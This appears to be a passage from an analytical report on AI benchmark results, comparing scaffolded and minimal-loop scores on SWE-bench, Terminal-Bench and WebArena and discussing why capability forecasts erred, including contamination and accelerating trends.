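SWE-bench has enough dated results to show roughly how long a later model took to beat an aided score in the minimal loop:

| Aided score to beat | Later score in mini-SWE-agent | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 62.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the best public scaffold, late 2024 | 65%, July 2025 | about 7 months |
| 80.9%, Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's scaffold, 24 November 2025 | 82.0%, Opus 4.7, released by 16 April 2026 | less than 5 months |
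| 87.6%, Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's scaffold, 16 April 2026 | 88.6%, Opus 4.8, tested by 1 September 2026 | less than 5 months |

SWE-bench's developers announced the score in the first row on the benchmark's site when they introduced mini-SWE-agent, then only 100 lines of Python. Models may have had the ability before this scaffold existed. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, scores 64.9% with mini-SWE-agent, so a suitable test two months earlier would probably have shown a shorter lag. The dates of the company scores come from a separate SWE-bench list of self-reported results.

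In all three rows, the later model had only a command line. It is less clear how much computation the aided models used. Pimpale and colleagues say that top scaffolds typically gave the model more tools or computation, and often included steps specific to the benchmark, such as isolating the bug and writing a test. Opus 4.7 cost $2.42 per issue in mini-SWE-agent, but there is no matching figure for Anthropic's scaffold. The lags therefore show when a model could do without the scaffold, but not whether it used the same amount of computation.

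The moving gap was not necessarily closing, even though lags on the fixed target were short. Opus 4.7 scored 5.6 points higher in Anthropic's scaffold than in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 4.1 points for Opus 4.5. For Qwen 3.7 Max, the developer's score was 11.6 points above Vals AI's result in the minimal loop. Different testers produced these scores, so the differences are only rough measures of the gap, but they give reason to doubt that it closed in early 2026.

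Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, shows the same split between the two targets. GPT-5 scored 49.6% in Codex and 35.2% in the Terminus 2 scaffold, about the same as in mini-SWE-agent (33.9%). GPT-5.2 then scored 54.0% in Terminus 2, which beat GPT-5's score in Codex. But GPT-5.2 scored 62.9% in Codex, so its own gap was still about 9 points.

The gap also persisted on Terminal-Bench after it had nearly disappeared on SWE-bench. Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2 and 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness. In a typical run, the model read about 755,000 tokens in Meta-Harness and 79,000 in Terminus 2, which may account for part of the gain. Among the 20 models that Guo and colleagues could compare in at least three scaffolds, the median difference between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points.

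Mathematics contests make it harder to measure how long a single model takes to catch up with a scaffolded system. Gai and colleagues cite an early system by Huang and Yang (2025) that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad using a simple loop. The loop kept a set of candidate solutions, expanded them and sometimes discarded those that failed verification. A later model may solve the same problems in one call, but by then it could have seen published solutions in training. New problems avoid this, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

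### An aided score still standing

WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites such as shops, forums and software repositories, and automatically checks whether they completed each task. With a specialised scaffold called WebOperator, GPT-4o completed 54.6% of the tasks. BrowserGym, a common interface for controlling a browser, is the closest setup to a minimal loop that has results for many models. With BrowserGym, GPT-4o scored 31.4% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 51.2%.

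In the results Guo and colleagues had collected by June 2026, no model in the plain interface had matched GPT-4o in its best scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro is about a year and a half newer than GPT-4o and much stronger on most tests, but it also had a large gap between its score in the plain interface and the 71.6% it scored in a specialised scaffold called OpAgent.

GPT-4o in WebOperator and Gemini 3 Pro in BrowserGym differ in more than the model. Published systems vary in how they show the page, which browser actions they allow, and how much they search and retry, and these two may differ in any of these ways. Newer models may also have passed 54.6% since.

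Under a stricter unaided condition, with no agent scaffold, the best score in the same collection is even older. GPT-4 Turbo set it at 16.5%, while GPT-3.5 reached 29.1% with a scaffold. But the collection has no scores without a scaffold for its newest models, so this record may have lasted only because nobody tested them that way.

### Why the forecasts missed

The gap on SWE-bench most plausibly shrank instead of growing because newer models were trained to reason. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecast almost entirely on models that had improved mainly through larger pretraining runs, and they warned that models trained to reason at length might progress faster. Scaffolds in late 2024 often made a model plan, test its work and try again. A model that has learned to do this by itself scores higher in a simple loop and gains less from such a scaffold. This would explain why one forecast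 was too low and the other too high.

But no one has tested this explanation directly. Turning up the thinking setting added only 2.4 points to Opus 4.5's score in mini-SWE-agent, but that measures the effect of extra thinking during use, not the effect of the training that taught the model to work this way. Developers may also have trained models specifically on software repair, as Hu and colleagues suspected. The second step of the forecast assumed a stable relationship between chat users' ratings and agent scores, but training aimed at coding agents could raise agent scores without raising chat ratings much.

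Such targeted training would also explain why scaffolds still mattered on Terminal-Bench and WebArena, where models from early 2026 gained 13 to 20 points from a better scaffold. A forecaster who watched only SWE-bench in those months would have concluded that models had nearly absorbed the gains from scaffolds.

Saturation did little to close the gap on SWE-bench for Opus 4.5, but it made the benchmark nearly useless soon afterwards. Vals AI stopped running SWE-bench on new models once scores had saturated. Correctly forecasting a tiny gap on it would now show no skill, because scores near the maximum guarantee one.

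Contamination, which can narrow the gap without any gain in ability, is harder to rule out. The SWE-bench issues and their human fixes come from public repositories. Epoch AI blocks internet access during its tests and deletes the later history of each repository, which stops a model from looking up a fix but not from remembering it. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors. If those tasks were impossible to solve fairly, no model could fairly score 97%. Models may have memorised some of the fixes, but a flawed task can also be passable without memorisation.

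Forecasts also erred when a steady trend sped up. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two models then substantially exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over one year, task length grows by a factor of 2.8 with a doubling time of eight months and 5.9 with one of 4.7 months, so a slight monthly underestimate of growth would have compounded to an error of about a factor of two.

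There were also very few data points, since only a handful of models lead the field in any year. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged this, and their intervals were wide. For their third benchmark, which tests machine-learning research, the 95% interval for reaching the level of human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Intervals that wide reflect the uncertainty but are of little use to a developer who must decide whether to build a scaffold this year.

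Most of the forecasts that missed underestimated what later models would do alone. These include the simple-scaffold forecast for SWE-bench, the claim that scale would not narrow the compositionality gap, and Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation for rare facts, although the last has not been tested directly on equally rare facts. Starace's rejected prediction erred the other way, since he expected the strongest models to depend less on their scaffold than they did. These cases are too few to justify a standard correction, and they do not all measure the same thing. On fixed targets, though, a forecaster who extends the unaided trend has so far been more likely to name a date that is too late than too early.
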